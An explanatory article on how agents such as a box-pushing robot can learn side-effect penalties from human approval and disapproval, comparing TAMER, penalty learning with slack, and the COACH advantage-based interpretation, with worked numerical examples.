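# Learning side-effect penalties from approval and disapproval of an agent's actions

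## Side effects and the idea of teaching by approval

In artificial intelligence, an agent is any system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a warehouse robot or a self-driving car. Agents plan with a simplified model of their surroundings, so they can damage things the model omits. An undesired effect of an agent's action that its model and objective leave out is called a negative side effect. One remedy is to have a person watch the agent at work and signal approval or disapproval, then turn those signals into a penalty that the agent weighs alongside its task.

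Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, collect cases of side effects from machines already in use. A robot vacuum cleaner in Florida ran over animal faeces and kept cleaning, smearing them around the house. Another, in South Korea, caught the hair of a woman asleep on the floor. Neither machine had broken down, and each was perhaps cleaning as well as its information allowed. Side effects can occur even when the objective is sound. In Boston, self-driving cars programmed not to run into obstacles stopped in front of seagulls that would not move. The cars lacked the information that they could edge forward to startle the birds, and the developers later added it.

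### A box and a rug

The standard example comes from *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022). A robot has to push a box from one place to another as fast as it can. Its model includes everything that affects speed, but not what happens to a rug when a box slides over it. The quickest route crosses the rug, so the robot takes it and dirties the rug.

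In the simulated version, the floor is a 15-by-15 grid and each move takes one unit of time. Pushing the box over one type of surface is a severe side effect with a penalty of 10, and pushing it over another type is a mild one with a penalty of 5. The first surface could be a pale wool rug, for example, and the second an old doormat. Elsewhere the penalty is 0.

A state describes the situation at one moment, which here means where the robot is, whether it is pushing the box, and what surface is underneath. An action is something the robot can do in that state, such as moving one square north. The policy is the rule by which the agent chooses an action in each state. The task reward measures progress on the assigned job, and here the robot loses one point for every move. The penalty function, *R_N(s, a)*, is learned and assigns a penalty, separate from the task reward, for the side effects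 of taking action *a* in state *s*. Pushing the box over the wool rug, for example, has *R_N* = 10.

The robot doesn't know this function at first and has to estimate it from examples. Saisubramanian and colleagues train a standard statistical model on the judged state-action pairs, using as features whether the robot is pushing the box and what the surface is. A judgment about one rug square therefore carries over to rug squares that nobody has judged. But a robot whose state description omits the surface will receive conflicting labels, "bad" and "good", for what it represents as the same action in the same state.

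Once the agent has estimated the penalty, it plans again, and researchers disagree about how the penalty should enter the plan. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024) adds it to the task reward with fixed weights, both set to one in the experiments. Suppose the robot can take either a direct route of 12 moves, with three pushes over the rug, or a way round of 30 moves. If the side effect is severe, with a penalty of 10 per push, the direct route totals 12 + 3 × 10 = 42, which is more than 30, so the robot goes round. If it is mild, with a penalty of 5, the direct route totals 12 + 3 × 5 = 27, so the robot crosses the rug.

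Saisubramanian and colleagues rank the two goals instead. The task comes first, and the agent may reduce side effects only within a slack, the largest loss in task performance that the user accepts. In the same example, the way round takes 18 extra moves. If the slack is below 18, the robot crosses the rug however severe the stain. If the slack is 18 or more, it goes round even to spare the doormat. Ranking the goals avoids the problem of summing minutes and cleaning bills, which have no common unit. It also limits the loss in task performance, though a user with a generous slack may spend a lot of time for a small improvement in cleanliness.

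### Avoidable effects, and effects that build up

A side effect is avoidable if some policy completes the task without it. This depends on the surroundings as much as on the robot. The stain is avoidable if there is bare floor along the wall, but not if the rug runs from wall to wall. Saisubramanian and colleagues check whether side effects are avoidable by deleting every action that has one and solving the task again. Any loss in expected reward is the minimum slack that a route without side effects requires. If no solution remains, no amount of slack will make such a route possible. The test works only if someone already knows which actions have side effects.

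Even when a side effect is avoidable, avoiding it may not be worthwhile. If the clean route takes ten times as long, the owner of the rug may prefer the shorter one. Much of the earlier work assumed that such trade-offs don't arise. An agent built on one method by Zhang, Durfee and Singh stops working when it finds that its side effects are unavoidable, which is more appropriate in a chemical plant than in a living room.

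Some side effects result from a single action, while others depend on a whole sequence of actions. The rug is stained as soon as the box slides over it, so one state and one action are enough to explain the stain. *Planning and Learning for Non-markovian Negative Side Effects Using Finite State Controllers*, by Srivastava, Saisubramanian and colleagues, gives the example of a car that drives fast through puddles. A passer-by may tolerate an occasional splash but not constant splashing. In one version of the example, driving fast through puddles with no pedestrians nearby is a mild side effect only if it makes up more than a quarter of the journey.

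No sum of penalties for single actions can reproduce that rule. If one splash on a long journey is harmless, its penalty must be zero, and then twenty splashes also have a penalty of zero. Adding a splash counter to the state would fix this, but Srivastava and colleagues point out that enlarging the state can make the original planning problem too hard to solve. Their learner instead uses judgments of whole journeys. Most research on approval considers only immediate effects, as in the box example. Saisubramanian and colleagues further restrict their method to effects that always follow the action, don't prevent the task from being completed and aren't catastrophic. The method is unsuitable for more serious effects because it ranks completing the task above avoiding damage.

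### Why designers cannot write the list themselves

Testing catches some side effects early enough for the manufacturer to put a penalty such as "rug: 10" into the model before shipping, which is simpler than learning it from feedback. Saisubramanian and colleagues give three reasons why knowledge of the other side effects is missing at design time.

Side effects are hard to foresee, partly because no finite description captures all the indirect consequences of an action. Philosophers and computer scientists have long known a version of this as the ramification problem. Products are also used in homes and streets that their designers never tested. The trouble with vacuum cleaners and hair, for example, came to light only after the machines went on sale in Asia, where more people lie on the floor. The last reason, which seems to me the most fundamental for this subject, is that many side effects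 violate somebody's preferences, and preferences differ between people and cultures.

The source for the hair case reports only that the problem appeared after deployment in Asia. The link to sleeping or sitting on the floor is an inference.

Better sensors would not solve this problem, because a robot may detect that it has scratched a wall and still have no information about whether anyone minds. Some researchers therefore penalise every departure from a baseline, such as the state the room would be in if the robot had done nothing. Saisubramanian and colleagues object that such a rule can penalise welcome changes along with unwelcome ones, because it doesn't account for what people prefer. Their own definition of the penalty includes a parameter for the user's tolerance, so two households with the same rug can assign different penalties to the same stain.

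### What a "good" or a "bad" costs the person who gives it

Evaluative feedback is a binary or graded signal of approval or disapproval for an agent's behaviour, which does not show what the agent should have done instead. The person who gives the feedback is the trainer. In *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, Knox and Stone (2009) require the trainer only to observe the behaviour, judge its quality and send a signal, by pressing a button or saying "yes" or "no".

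A person can teach by approval and disapproval without being able to do the task. Few people can fly a helicopter by remote control, but many can tell when someone else is flying it badly. Another drawback of demonstrations is that people often do not demonstrate the behaviour they would want from a machine, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) notes. And if a demonstrator goes round the rug on the left, a learner that treats every departure from the demonstration as harmful will wrongly penalise the route on the right.

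The trainer does not have to program anything or even explain what was wrong. The overview by Saisubramanian and colleagues describes a car that swerves left and right to find its position in the lane. A passenger startled by the swerving can press "bad" without knowing how lane keeping works.

The trainer also doesn't have to decide how many minutes of delay would be as bad as a dirty rug. In their simulations, Saisubramanian and colleagues turn approval into a penalty of zero and disapproval into one fixed number, the largest penalty in the problem, though somebody still had to choose that number.

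Approval or disapproval alone also carries little information. *CueLearner* (2025) argues against scalar signals for this reason and proposes feedback that indicates how an action should change. Kaufmann and colleagues add that a judgement of a single action has no built-in point of comparison, so the trainer has to keep their judgements consistent. In Anand and Saisubramanian's simulations, the agent needed more samples to learn about side effects from approval than from corrections.

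In those side-effect simulations, a program rather than a person generated all the approval feedback from the known penalties, and Anand and Saisubramanian assume that any feedback given is immediate and accurate. Knox and Stone used lay trainers, but on two ordinary tasks with a performance score, and did not measure side effects. The case for learning penalties from approval therefore combines two bodies of evidence that barely overlap.

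### Three things called approval

In everyday use, "approval" can mean a judgment made after an act, an answer to a hypothetical question, or permission to act. Research papers use the word just as loosely, and the differences affect what happens to the rug.

Knox and Stone describe feedback on actions the robot has already executed. It pushes the box, and the trainer sees the result and presses "bad". The trainer is judging an actual outcome, but the feedback comes only after the rug is dirty.

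A robot can ask about an action it has never taken. In Saisubramanian and colleagues' approval condition, the agent picks state-action pairs at random, without repeats, and asks whether each would be acceptable. The robot can therefore learn about the rug without dirtying it, and can ask about parts of the floor that its usual route would miss. But the person has to imagine the consequences, and Saisubramanian and colleagues concede that people may find it difficult to judge an action without seeing the behaviour it belongs to.

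A person can prevent an action by stopping the robot before it acts. The same authors simulate a version of this called corrections, in which a person monitors the robot, halts it at an unacceptable action and names an acceptable one to take in that state. The learner then marks every other action in that state as unacceptable, even harmless ones. If the person does not intervene, the learner marks the robot's action as acceptable. Corrections needed few samples in the simulations but required constant supervision. An emergency stop gives the learner less information because it does not include an alternative action, and Kaufmann and colleagues class it as a supplement to other feedback.

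The same issue now arises when software agents ask for permission. *HAS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for systems in which people work with language-model agents, assesses, among other things, whether an agent's requests for human authorization are warranted. A supervisor can't refuse an action the agent never asks about, but will tire if the agent asks about everything.

### Rival readings of the same signal

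Some methods treat approval as a fixed label on an action. Knox and Stone's TAMER learns to predict the trainer's signal for each state-action pair and picks the action with the highest predicted signal. Advise, which *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) builds on, likewise keeps a tally of "right" and "wrong" for each pair.

Another view treats approval as a comment on the agent's current behaviour. COACH, a 2017 method, takes the signal as an estimate of the advantage, or how much better or worse an action is than what the agent's current policy would achieve on average in that state. *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation* (2025), a survey, considers this a closer match to how human feedback changes as the agent learns. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concludes more broadly that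 human feedback is not an ordinary reward.

Suppose that the robot has always dragged its box across the middle of the rug, and today it clips only a corner. The trainer presses "good". If the robot treats this as a fixed label, it learns a penalty of zero for pushing a box over the corner of a rug. But the trainer may have meant only that the robot did better than before, in which case the corner may still deserve a penalty of 5 or 10. Those who favour judging actions before execution would have the trainer inspect the planned route instead. The trainer would then have no earlier stain to compare it with, and could reject the route before the robot took it.

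Choosing between these views leaves open whether the rug must get dirty before anyone can object, and whether a bare "bad" can distinguish a penalty of 5 from one of 10. The trainer's signals are also ambiguous. A trainer who presses the button may have disliked the slow route without noticing the stain, or may be responding two seconds late to an earlier push. A trainer who presses nothing may be content or may have left the room. Even an attentive trainer will miss some damage, such as a scratch on the boards beneath the rug, and it is an open question whether a language model would notice more.

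## Approval as a fixed label on an action

The simplest way for a robot to use a "bad" from its trainer is to treat it as a fixed label on the action that received it. This assumes that the trainer has a settled opinion of, for example, pushing a box over a rug, and expresses that opinion with each button press. The robot then has to learn to predict the label for squares of rug that nobody has commented on. TAMER and the method that Saisubramanian and colleagues use for side effects both work this way, although they use the predicted labels very differently.

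### Why a label might be enough

In reinforcement learning, an agent improves by trial and error from numerical rewards. These rewards often come late, which makes learning harder. A robot that scores a point only when the box arrives has to work out which of its thirty moves earned the point. The usual solution is to judge an action by its return, the sum of the rewards that follow it, with later rewards counting for less. Estimating returns well can take very many trials.

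Knox and Stone argue that an attentive trainer already considers an action's later consequences when judging it. A trainer who sees the robot turn towards the rug can foresee the stain and press "bad" straight away. Because that signal already reflects the stain, the robot does not need to estimate the consequences again. It can use supervised learning to predict the trainer's signal from the state and action. Many standard regression methods are suitable, as long as they can learn from new examples as they arrive and generalise to situations the trainer never judged.

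The alternative is to feed approval to a standard learner as a reward. An earlier agent by Thomaz and Breazeal, which learned in a virtual kitchen, added the trainer's signals to the task reward and tried to maximise the total over time. Knox and Stone regard this summing as wasted computation, since the trainer's signals already determine what to do in each state. Summing can also do harm if, for example, the trainer presses "good", worth +1, after every clean push. A robot that maximises total expected approval will then prefer a clean route of 30 moves to a clean route of 12, and would collect even more approval by never arriving. A robot that only compares the predicted approval of its next actions gains nothing from the extra moves.

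### TAMER step by step

TAMER, short for "Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement", assumes that the trainer has some hidden function *H(s, a)*, which gives the approval they would express for action *a* in state *s*. The agent keeps an estimate of it, written *Ĥ*, and repeats the same short cycle at every step:

1. It collects the signal *h*, if any, that the trainer has sent since the last step.
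2. If there is a signal, it subtracts its own prediction for the action just taken. The difference is the error.
3. It adjusts *Ĥ* by a small fraction of that error.
4. It reads the new state, predicts the trainer's signal for every available action, and takes the action with the highest prediction.

In the version that Knox and Stone tested, *Ĥ* is a linear model, so its prediction is a weighted sum of the situation's features. A robot might have one feature for "pushing over rug" and another for "pushing over bare floor", both with weight 0, and use 0.2 as the fraction in step 3. The robot pushes the box onto the rug and the trainer sends −1. The error is −1 − 0 = −1, so the rug weight falls to −0.2. At the next junction the robot predicts −0.2 for the rug and 0 for the floor, so it takes the floor. Because the weight applies to rug in general, one press has changed the robot's behaviour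 on every rug square in the house. If the robot ends up on the rug again and receives another −1, the error is −0.8 and the weight falls to −0.36.

TAMER does not update the model when the trainer gives no feedback. In tasks too fast for a trainer to react to single actions, it spreads each feedback signal over the agent's most recent actions.

In step 4, the agent considers only its next action. Reinforcement learning usually controls how far ahead an agent plans with the discount factor, which sets how much a reward one step later counts compared with a reward now. *Prosody as a Teaching Signal for Agent Learning* (2024), which re-implements TAMER for a study of trainers' voices, sets the discount factor to zero and replaces the task reward entirely with the learned feedback function, so only the trainer considers an action's later consequences.

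Knox and Stone require only that *Ĥ* rank the actions available in a state in the same order as *H* does. After the first press above, the model predicts −0.2 where the trainer sends −1, and the robot still picks the right route. With few signals and small adjustments, the predictions may never reach the trainer's true values, but this doesn't affect a TAMER agent's choices as long as the ranking is right.

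Most learning agents make some random moves to avoid getting stuck on the action they currently rate highest. Knox and Stone found that their agents didn't need these. If the trainer keeps disapproving of a poor action, its predicted approval eventually drops below that of another action, and the agent tries that one instead. They allow an exception for good actions that the trainer doesn't know about, since the trainer then won't object to the mediocre action the agent already prefers.

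### What the trainers achieved

Knox and Stone tested TAMER with nine people training agents to play Tetris and nineteen training agents on Mountain Car, a standard task in which a car must rock back and forth between two slopes to build enough momentum to climb out. The experimenters told the trainers what counted as a good score, but not what features the agent used or how it learned. At least a quarter of the trainers in each task couldn't program. The trainers watched a simulation and pressed one key to approve and another to disapprove.

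Tetris suits the idea of a label particularly well because each action is the final placement of a piece, the agent makes less than one placement a second, and the trainer can see the result on the board. After two practice runs, trainers brought their agents to an average of 65.89 lines per game by the third game. A standard trial-and-error learner that Knox and Stone ran cleared about 30 lines per game after hundreds of games, and a stronger published one reached 50 after about 120. Other methods eventually did far better than the trainers' agents. A genetic algorithm cleared more than 586,000 lines per game, but it needed 3,000 games to do so and had learned nothing by game 500. Most trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think they could improve the agent further.

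In Mountain Car the agent acts about every 150 milliseconds, too fast for anyone to label a single action. The human-trained agents still beat an autonomous learner tuned for quick results. They also outperformed a second autonomous learner, tuned for performance over twenty episodes, for the first five episodes, and then did about as well as it did. Agents with the five best trainers outperformed both autonomous learners throughout, while agents with the five worst did somewhat worse than the second. The four trainers without a computer science background did as well as the fifteen with one, or marginally better.

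In these experiments, Knox and Stone compared TAMER with agents that had no trainer. They did not test other interpretations of the same button presses, such as reading them as comments on the agent's recent improvement. The experiments therefore show that treating approval as a fixed label is good enough to teach two games quickly, but they don't establish whether trainers mean it that way.

### From chosen features to raw images

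A linear model depends on someone choosing good features. For Tetris, Knox and Stone described each placement by how it changed a set of measurements of the board. A home robot with a camera starts with thousands of pixels and no labels for objects such as rugs.

*Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) replaced the linear model with a deep neural network and tested it on the Atari game Bowling. The input is the two latest screens of 160 by 160 pixels, or 51,200 numbers. A quarter of an hour of button presses is far too little feedback to train a network on an input that large, so part of the network is trained beforehand, using screens from an agent that plays at random. It is trained to compress game images to 100 numbers and redraw the images from them. The compressing half then stays fixed, and the feedback trains only a small network on top of it.

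The other change lets the agent learn from each press many times. Trainers sent a signal about once every 25 steps. Warnell and colleagues store every signal with the behaviour it probably referred to, and train on a sample from this store every ten steps. They also fit each of those actions to the signal separately, whereas the original TAMER fits a weighted blend of them. They think separate fitting is closer to what a trainer means by pressing a button.

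Nine people each trained an agent for 15 minutes, after a ten-minute practice session. All nine agents at least matched their trainer's score at the game, and six beat it. Nine trainers also tried the original TAMER on the same images, but it learned nothing useful in that time.

*CREW* (2024) extends Deep TAMER to continuous actions, such as steering by any angle rather than just left or right. *GUIDE* (2024) uses that version as a baseline in a study with 50 adult trainers, who gave ten minutes of feedback per task. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) cites evidence that agents can do better on hard visual tasks when they treat real-time feedback as an ordinary reward. If so, summing approval is less of a mistake in practice than the 12-move and 30-move routes suggest, at least for graded signals that arrive continuously.

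### Fitting a penalty beside the task

TAMER discards the task reward and lets the trainer define everything, which loses a lot if the robot already does its job. In *A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects*, Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2020) assume that the manufacturer has tested the robot's model of its task and that the model is sound. Rebuilding the reward whenever an owner complains could damage that model, and would mean taking the robot out of service until someone had checked the new behaviour. They therefore leave the task reward untouched and learn the penalty function *R_N* separately. Their 2022 article, which contains the box and rug example, develops the same procedure.

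The robot first collects judgments on randomly chosen state-action pairs. It assigns a penalty of 0 to approved pairs and a constant penalty *k* to disapproved pairs, with *k* = 10 in the box problem. Under strict approval, every pair with a side effect receives the penalty *k*, while under lenient approval only pairs with severe side effects do.

The robot then fits a random forest to these labels. A random forest is a collection of decision trees that each sort cases by simple questions, such as whether the robot is pushing the box and what surface lies beneath it. The forest's prediction is the average over the trees, so it can fall between 0 and *k* when the evidence is mixed. Saisubramanian and colleagues choose the forest's settings by repeatedly training it on two thirds of the data and measuring its errors on the remaining third.

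Finally, the robot plans its route again, with the task ranked above the penalty. This ordering is called lexicographic because dictionaries sort words by their first letter and use the second only to break ties. Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, define the aim as maximising one reward signal, then maximising the next without reducing the first. Applied strictly, this rule would spare the rug only when a clean route was exactly as fast as the dirty one. The slack relaxes the rule, so the robot picks the policy with the smallest total penalty among all those within the slack.

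Other researchers choose the opposite order. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) ranks safety above path length in a navigation example, so the robot takes the longer path that avoids the unsafe region altogether. With a weighted penalty, the robot cuts through a corner of the region to save time. Ranking safety first suits the catastrophic effects that Saisubramanian and colleagues leave out.

### Working out the slack

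Suppose the fastest route takes 10 steps and crosses three squares of rug, and the fastest route that avoids the rug takes 13. The test for avoidable side effects deletes every action that has a side effect, which gives a minimum slack of 13 − 10 = 3. A user who allows a slack of only 2 rules out every route longer than 12 steps, so the robot crosses the rug again, and further disapproval will not stop it.

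The penalty can still improve the robot's choice among 12-step routes. If one of them crosses only one square of rug, its total penalty is 10 instead of 30, and the robot will take it.

When the rug runs from wall to wall, the test gives no usable slack, so someone has to choose a number. Saisubramanian and colleagues used 15 per cent of the task's expected cost in their experiments, because problems with avoidable side effects typically needed no more. The detour around this rug adds 30 per cent, which is more than most of the detours in their problems. They also tried giving the robot between 40 and 100 per cent of the slack their algorithm had calculated. Side effects tended to fall as the slack rose, and the time to finish the task changed little.

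The planner's rule is stricter than the example suggests, because the formulation that Saisubramanian and colleagues adopt limits the loss from each action separately. The planner allows an action only if the resulting loss to the task is at most *η = (1 − γ)δ*, where *δ* is the slack and *γ* is the discount factor, 0.95 in the experiments. A slack of 3 therefore allows a loss of 0.15 per action, which keeps the total discounted loss to at most 3. But a detour's loss isn't spread evenly across its actions. If the two routes part at the first move, that move loses about 1.7 steps after discounting, so a planner that followed the rule exactly could reject a detour that the overall slack allows.

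The weighted sum uses no slack. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) uses an earlier version, which subtracts *β* times the agent's impact on its surroundings from the task reward. With a suitable *β*, the agent walks around a vase to avoid breaking it but still breaks eggs when the task calls for it. Saisubramanian and colleagues tested an adapted version and found that it performed poorly however many queries they allowed. This is weaker evidence against the method than it seems, because its original assumptions didn't hold in their setting and they had to rebuild it around a learned model of side effects. When they gave it a perfect model instead, it sometimes came close to the best achievable result.

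### Where the approval came from

In these experiments, all the approval came from an oracle instead of a person. The oracle was a program with access to the true penalties, and it answered the robot's random questions. The robot had two tasks, pushing the box and driving past puddles, each with five simulated layouts of 15 by 15 squares. With strict approval, 500 answers were enough to reduce side effects substantially in the layouts where the robot could avoid them.

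Random questions have a statistical advantage because a robot that learns only along its usual route collects many near-identical examples from one part of the floor and none from elsewhere. In the driving task, Saisubramanian and colleagues mapped where each kind of feedback came from and found that the methods based on random sampling covered more of the possible states. They attribute those methods' better performance to this wider coverage.

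The test of generalisation was easy, though. In the box problem, the forest's input had only two features, whether the robot was pushing and which of three surfaces it was on. That makes six kinds of state, and 500 answers are plenty to cover them. Anand and Saisubramanian count three kinds of state in a later navigation task (concrete, dry grass and grass with a puddle). A living room has many more surfaces, and the differences that matter to its owner may not come as predefined categories.

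Anand and Saisubramanian also improve on picking questions blindly. In simulation, their robot groups similar states into clusters and begins by asking about each cluster equally. After every round, it measures how much the new answers differ from its predictions and asks more about the clusters where it was most wrong. If its predictions for bare floor keep being right, it soon asks mostly about the rug.

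When people give the feedback, who initiates it seems to matter as well as what it is about. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compared feedback that people working beside a robot volunteered with feedback that the system requested. Requested feedback, the only kind a robot uses if it relies on asking 500 random questions, was less informative about how safe people felt, even though there was more of it.

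Simulated answers still have some value. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) warns that models trained only on simulated feedback may not cope with human inconsistency, but its method performed well when eight participants rated clips of simulated movement. This is only modest reassurance for the side-effect experiments, because rating a clip is easier than judging an isolated action the rater has never seen.

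### When the robot cannot represent the rug

The method depends on the robot having the right features. Saisubramanian and colleagues repeated the box experiment with the surface type removed, so the forest's only input was whether the robot was pushing. In the driving task, they removed the puddles and pedestrians and left only the speed. Learning failed in both tasks, although the oracle's answers were as accurate as before.

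Suppose a fifth of the floor is rug. Then a fifth of the questions about pushing the box are answered "bad", worth 10, and the rest "good", worth 0. A forest that cannot separate the two groups predicts their average, a penalty of 2 for every push anywhere. If every step is a push, the 10-step route over the rug has a total penalty of 20 and the 13-step clean route has 26. The learned penalty is therefore lower for the route over the rug, and further feedback only makes the robot more confident in the estimate of 2.

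The robot's position partly solves this problem. The *Multi-Objective Approach* paper points out that a robot can learn to avoid the rug by its location, which is already part of its state, and that knowing the surface type would let it generalise further. A robot that relied on location would need an answer about almost every square, and would be wrong as soon as somebody moved the rug. The paper leaves adding new features to future work.

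Even with a camera, a learner can discard information about the rug before it reaches the model. Deep TAMER's image compressor is trained to reconstruct the screen and is fixed before any feedback arrives. If a pale stain on a pale rug changes the image very little, that training does not ensure that the compressor preserves it.

Another experiment in the 2022 article combines missing features with the task-first ordering. The simulated trainer judged actions that the robot had carried out. The robot disabled whatever the trainer disapproved of and planned again, but if the new plan exceeded the slack, it discarded the feedback and ran its original plan. Saisubramanian and colleagues set the slack to zero in the box task, and up to 500 judgments failed to reduce the side effects. They blame both the slack and the missing surface type. Changing the room worked, for example by laying a protective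 sheet over the rug. This required the simulated user to watch no more than five runs, and the robot didn't have to learn anything.

### A whole policy or a penalty

TAMER and the penalty method both fit a regression to labelled actions, but they use the result differently. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* classes TAMER as reward replacement, because the trainer's predicted approval takes the place of the task reward. The trainer teaches the whole policy, including how to reach the goal, and settles every trade-off between speed and cleanliness, so no slack is necessary. In the penalty method, the trainer has no say over how the robot pushes boxes and can only add a penalty, which the planner weighs under a rule fixed in advance. A careless trainer can therefore ruin a TAMER agent's performance at its task, but can slow the penalty method's robot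 by no more than the slack.

The two methods also need labels that mean different things. A TAMER agent never looks ahead, so its trainer must consider later consequences when judging an action. The penalty method's planner looks ahead and adds up the penalties along the route, so each label must cover only the immediate effect of one action. The best argument for TAMER, that human trainers already look ahead, therefore counts against the penalty method. Suppose the robot, still on bare floor, turns towards the rug, and a far-sighted trainer presses "bad". This is an ideal signal for TAMER. The penalty method, however, records a penalty of 10 for pushing a box over bare floor, which raises the predicted penalty for bare floor throughout the house, and then adds the rug's penalty as well. The simulated oracle could not make this mistake because it looked up the penalty of a single action each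 time. If Knox and Stone are right about how people judge, human trainers would make it often.

The size of the number also matters more for a penalty. TAMER only needs to rank the available actions correctly. A planner that compares three squares of rug with one square of something worse needs penalties it can add, but *k* is the same for every disapproved action, however bad the action is.

Both methods assume that a label keeps its meaning. Knox and Stone doubted this. They expected trainers to raise their standards as the agent improved, though they had not tested this, and they wanted a model that keeps adjusting to those changes. The random forest does not account for such changes and gives a "good" from the robot's clumsy first day the same weight as one from last week.

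## Approval as a comment on the agent's current behaviour

If trainers raise their standards as an agent improves, they can label the same action "good" in the first week and "bad" in the third, although it does the same damage both times. A robot that treats each label as a fact about the action will then find that the labels contradict each other. On the view that approval is a comment on the agent's current behaviour, the labels are consistent, because the trainer is comparing the action with what they have come to expect from that agent.

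### One step, three ratings

MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, tested this with a virtual dog. They asked paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to train the dog to walk across a grid to a yellow square as fast as possible without going through any green cells. They told each trainer that their dog had already had some training and was now "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and showed them examples of all three. Bad dogs walked straight through the green cells, alright dogs avoided them but took a longer route than necessary, and good dogs took the shortest route that avoided them.

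After every step, the trainer rated the dog on a slider from −50 to 50. The negative half covered scolding and a mild electric shock, zero meant "do nothing", and the positive half covered praise and treats. The dog walked the course three times, following a script. In the first two rounds it behaved as described. In the third round every dog took the alright route, so all the trainers saw the same first step from the same square.

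Trainers who had watched a bad dog gave that step a median rating of +24, compared with −23.5 after an alright dog and −18 after a good dog. The bad-dog group differed significantly from both other groups, which did not differ significantly from each other.

The finding about disapproval is better supported than the finding about approval. When the dog had behaved badly beforehand, the mean rating was only 9.8, far below the median, so even then some trainers must have rated the step well below zero. MacGlashan and colleagues also don't state how many people took part.

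The alright route never touches the green, so its only fault is that it is slow. The experiment therefore shows that people's verdict on a harmless detour depends on what the dog did before. Verdicts on side effects, such as a dirty doormat, would probably shift in the same way, but nobody in this study rated mild damage after severe damage.

### Better or worse than usual

MacGlashan and colleagues propose that people's feedback resembles the advantage, which Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021), in *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, describe as the relative gain from an action over the average action taken in that state. In symbols:

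*A^π(s, a) = Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s)*

Here *π* is the agent's current policy. *V^π(s)* is the expected total discounted reward from state *s* if the agent follows *π*. *Q^π(s, a)* is the expected total if the agent takes action *a* first and then follows *π*. The difference, *Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s)*, is how much taking *a* raises or lowers the expected total.

A robot with a single decision to make can push its box over the wool rug, worth −10, or over bare floor, worth 0 (ignoring travel time for now). If it chooses the floor with probability *p*, its average result is *V* = −10(1 − *p*), and the advantage of the floor is 0 − *V* = 10(1 − *p*). That advantage is 9 when the robot takes the floor one time in ten, 5 when it does so half the time, 1 at nine times in ten, and zero once it always does. Pushing over the floor is still worth 0, but the average has risen to 0 as well. The advantage of any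 action approaches zero in the same way when the agent takes it nearly all the time, because *V* approaches that action's *Q*.

This would explain why trainers stop praising good behaviour once it has become a habit. MacGlashan and colleagues point to two other habits of animal trainers that fit the formula. Trainers react more strongly to a large change than to a small one. They also praise a half-right action while it is an improvement and punish it later, which leads the learner towards the target in stages. Adding the doormat, worth −5, to the example reproduces this last habit:

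| Action | Advantage while the robot always crosses the rug | Advantage once the robot always keeps to bare floor |
|---|---|---|
| Push over the wool rug | 0 | −10 |
| Push over the doormat | +5 | −5 |
| Push over bare floor | +10 | 0 |

In the middle column the usual result is −10, so the push over the doormat scores −5 − (−10) = +5 and the trainer praises it. In the right-hand column the usual result is 0, so the same push scores −5.

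A robot that always stains the wool rug has an advantage of zero when it does so again, so a trainer who signalled the pure advantage would never object. But in the dog experiment, the alright dogs repeated their usual route in the third round, which also has an advantage of zero, and the trainers still gave the first step −23.5. The formula also predicts the harshest ratings after a good dog, but the ratings there were, if anything, milder. Perhaps trainers had expected some progress after two rounds, or perhaps they also compare the dog with the behaviour they want. The data give stronger support to the claim that expectations matter than to this particular formula.

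### One penalty for two periods

Suppose a trainer does judge roughly as in the table, and the robot learns a fixed penalty from the labels. Under the scheme that Saisubramanian and colleagues use, "good" means a penalty of 0 and "bad" means 10. The trainer labels crossing the doormat "good" while the robot is still ruining the rug, and "bad" after it has stopped. If the two labels are equally common, the learner's average is 5, which happens to be right. If eight in ten labels date from the early period, the average is 2, and if eight in ten are recent, it is 8. The estimate depends only on when the robot crossed the doormat.

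Graded signals don't help. Equal numbers of +5 and −5 ratings average to zero, so the learner treats dirtying the doormat as neutral. But a robot will probably try the doormat mostly while it is giving up the rug, and the bare floor mostly afterwards. Suppose it collects ten ratings of each. Eight of the doormat's ratings are early and two are late, which gives an average of (8 × 5 − 2 × 5)/10 = +3. Two of the floor's ratings are early and eight are late, which gives (2 × 10 + 8 × 0)/10 = +2. The learner therefore ranks the doormat above the bare floor, and more ratings in the same proportions would only increase its confidence in this ranking.

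Discarding old labels would remove the contradiction, but it would also remove most of the evidence about things the robot no longer does, which is the evidence it most needs to keep. The simulated oracle in the side-effect experiments did not cause this problem because it had no expectations of the robot.

### How COACH uses a signal

MacGlashan and colleagues built the COACH algorithm (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) on the advantage view. Many reinforcement learning programs combine an actor, which is the policy, with a critic, which estimates after each move how much better or worse things went than expected. On average, the critic's estimate equals the advantage. If a trainer's signals also estimate the advantage, the trainer can replace the critic, and the program needs only an actor.

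After each signal, COACH changes the policy by

*Δθ = α · f · ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)*

The policy's adjustable parameters are *θ*, the trainer's signal is *f*, and *α* is a small step size. The gradient, *∇π(s, a)*, is the direction to move *θ* to make action *a* more likely. Dividing by *π(s, a)*, the action's current probability, compensates for common actions receiving more signals than rare ones.

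For example, suppose the robot has one preference number each for rug and floor, and the usual softmax rule turns these into probabilities. The two options start equally likely, and the step size is 0.2. If the robot pushes the box over the rug and the trainer sends −1, the preference for the rug falls by 0.1 and that for the floor rises by 0.1. The probability of taking the rug then drops from 50 to about 45 per cent. A +1 would have raised it to about 55 per cent.

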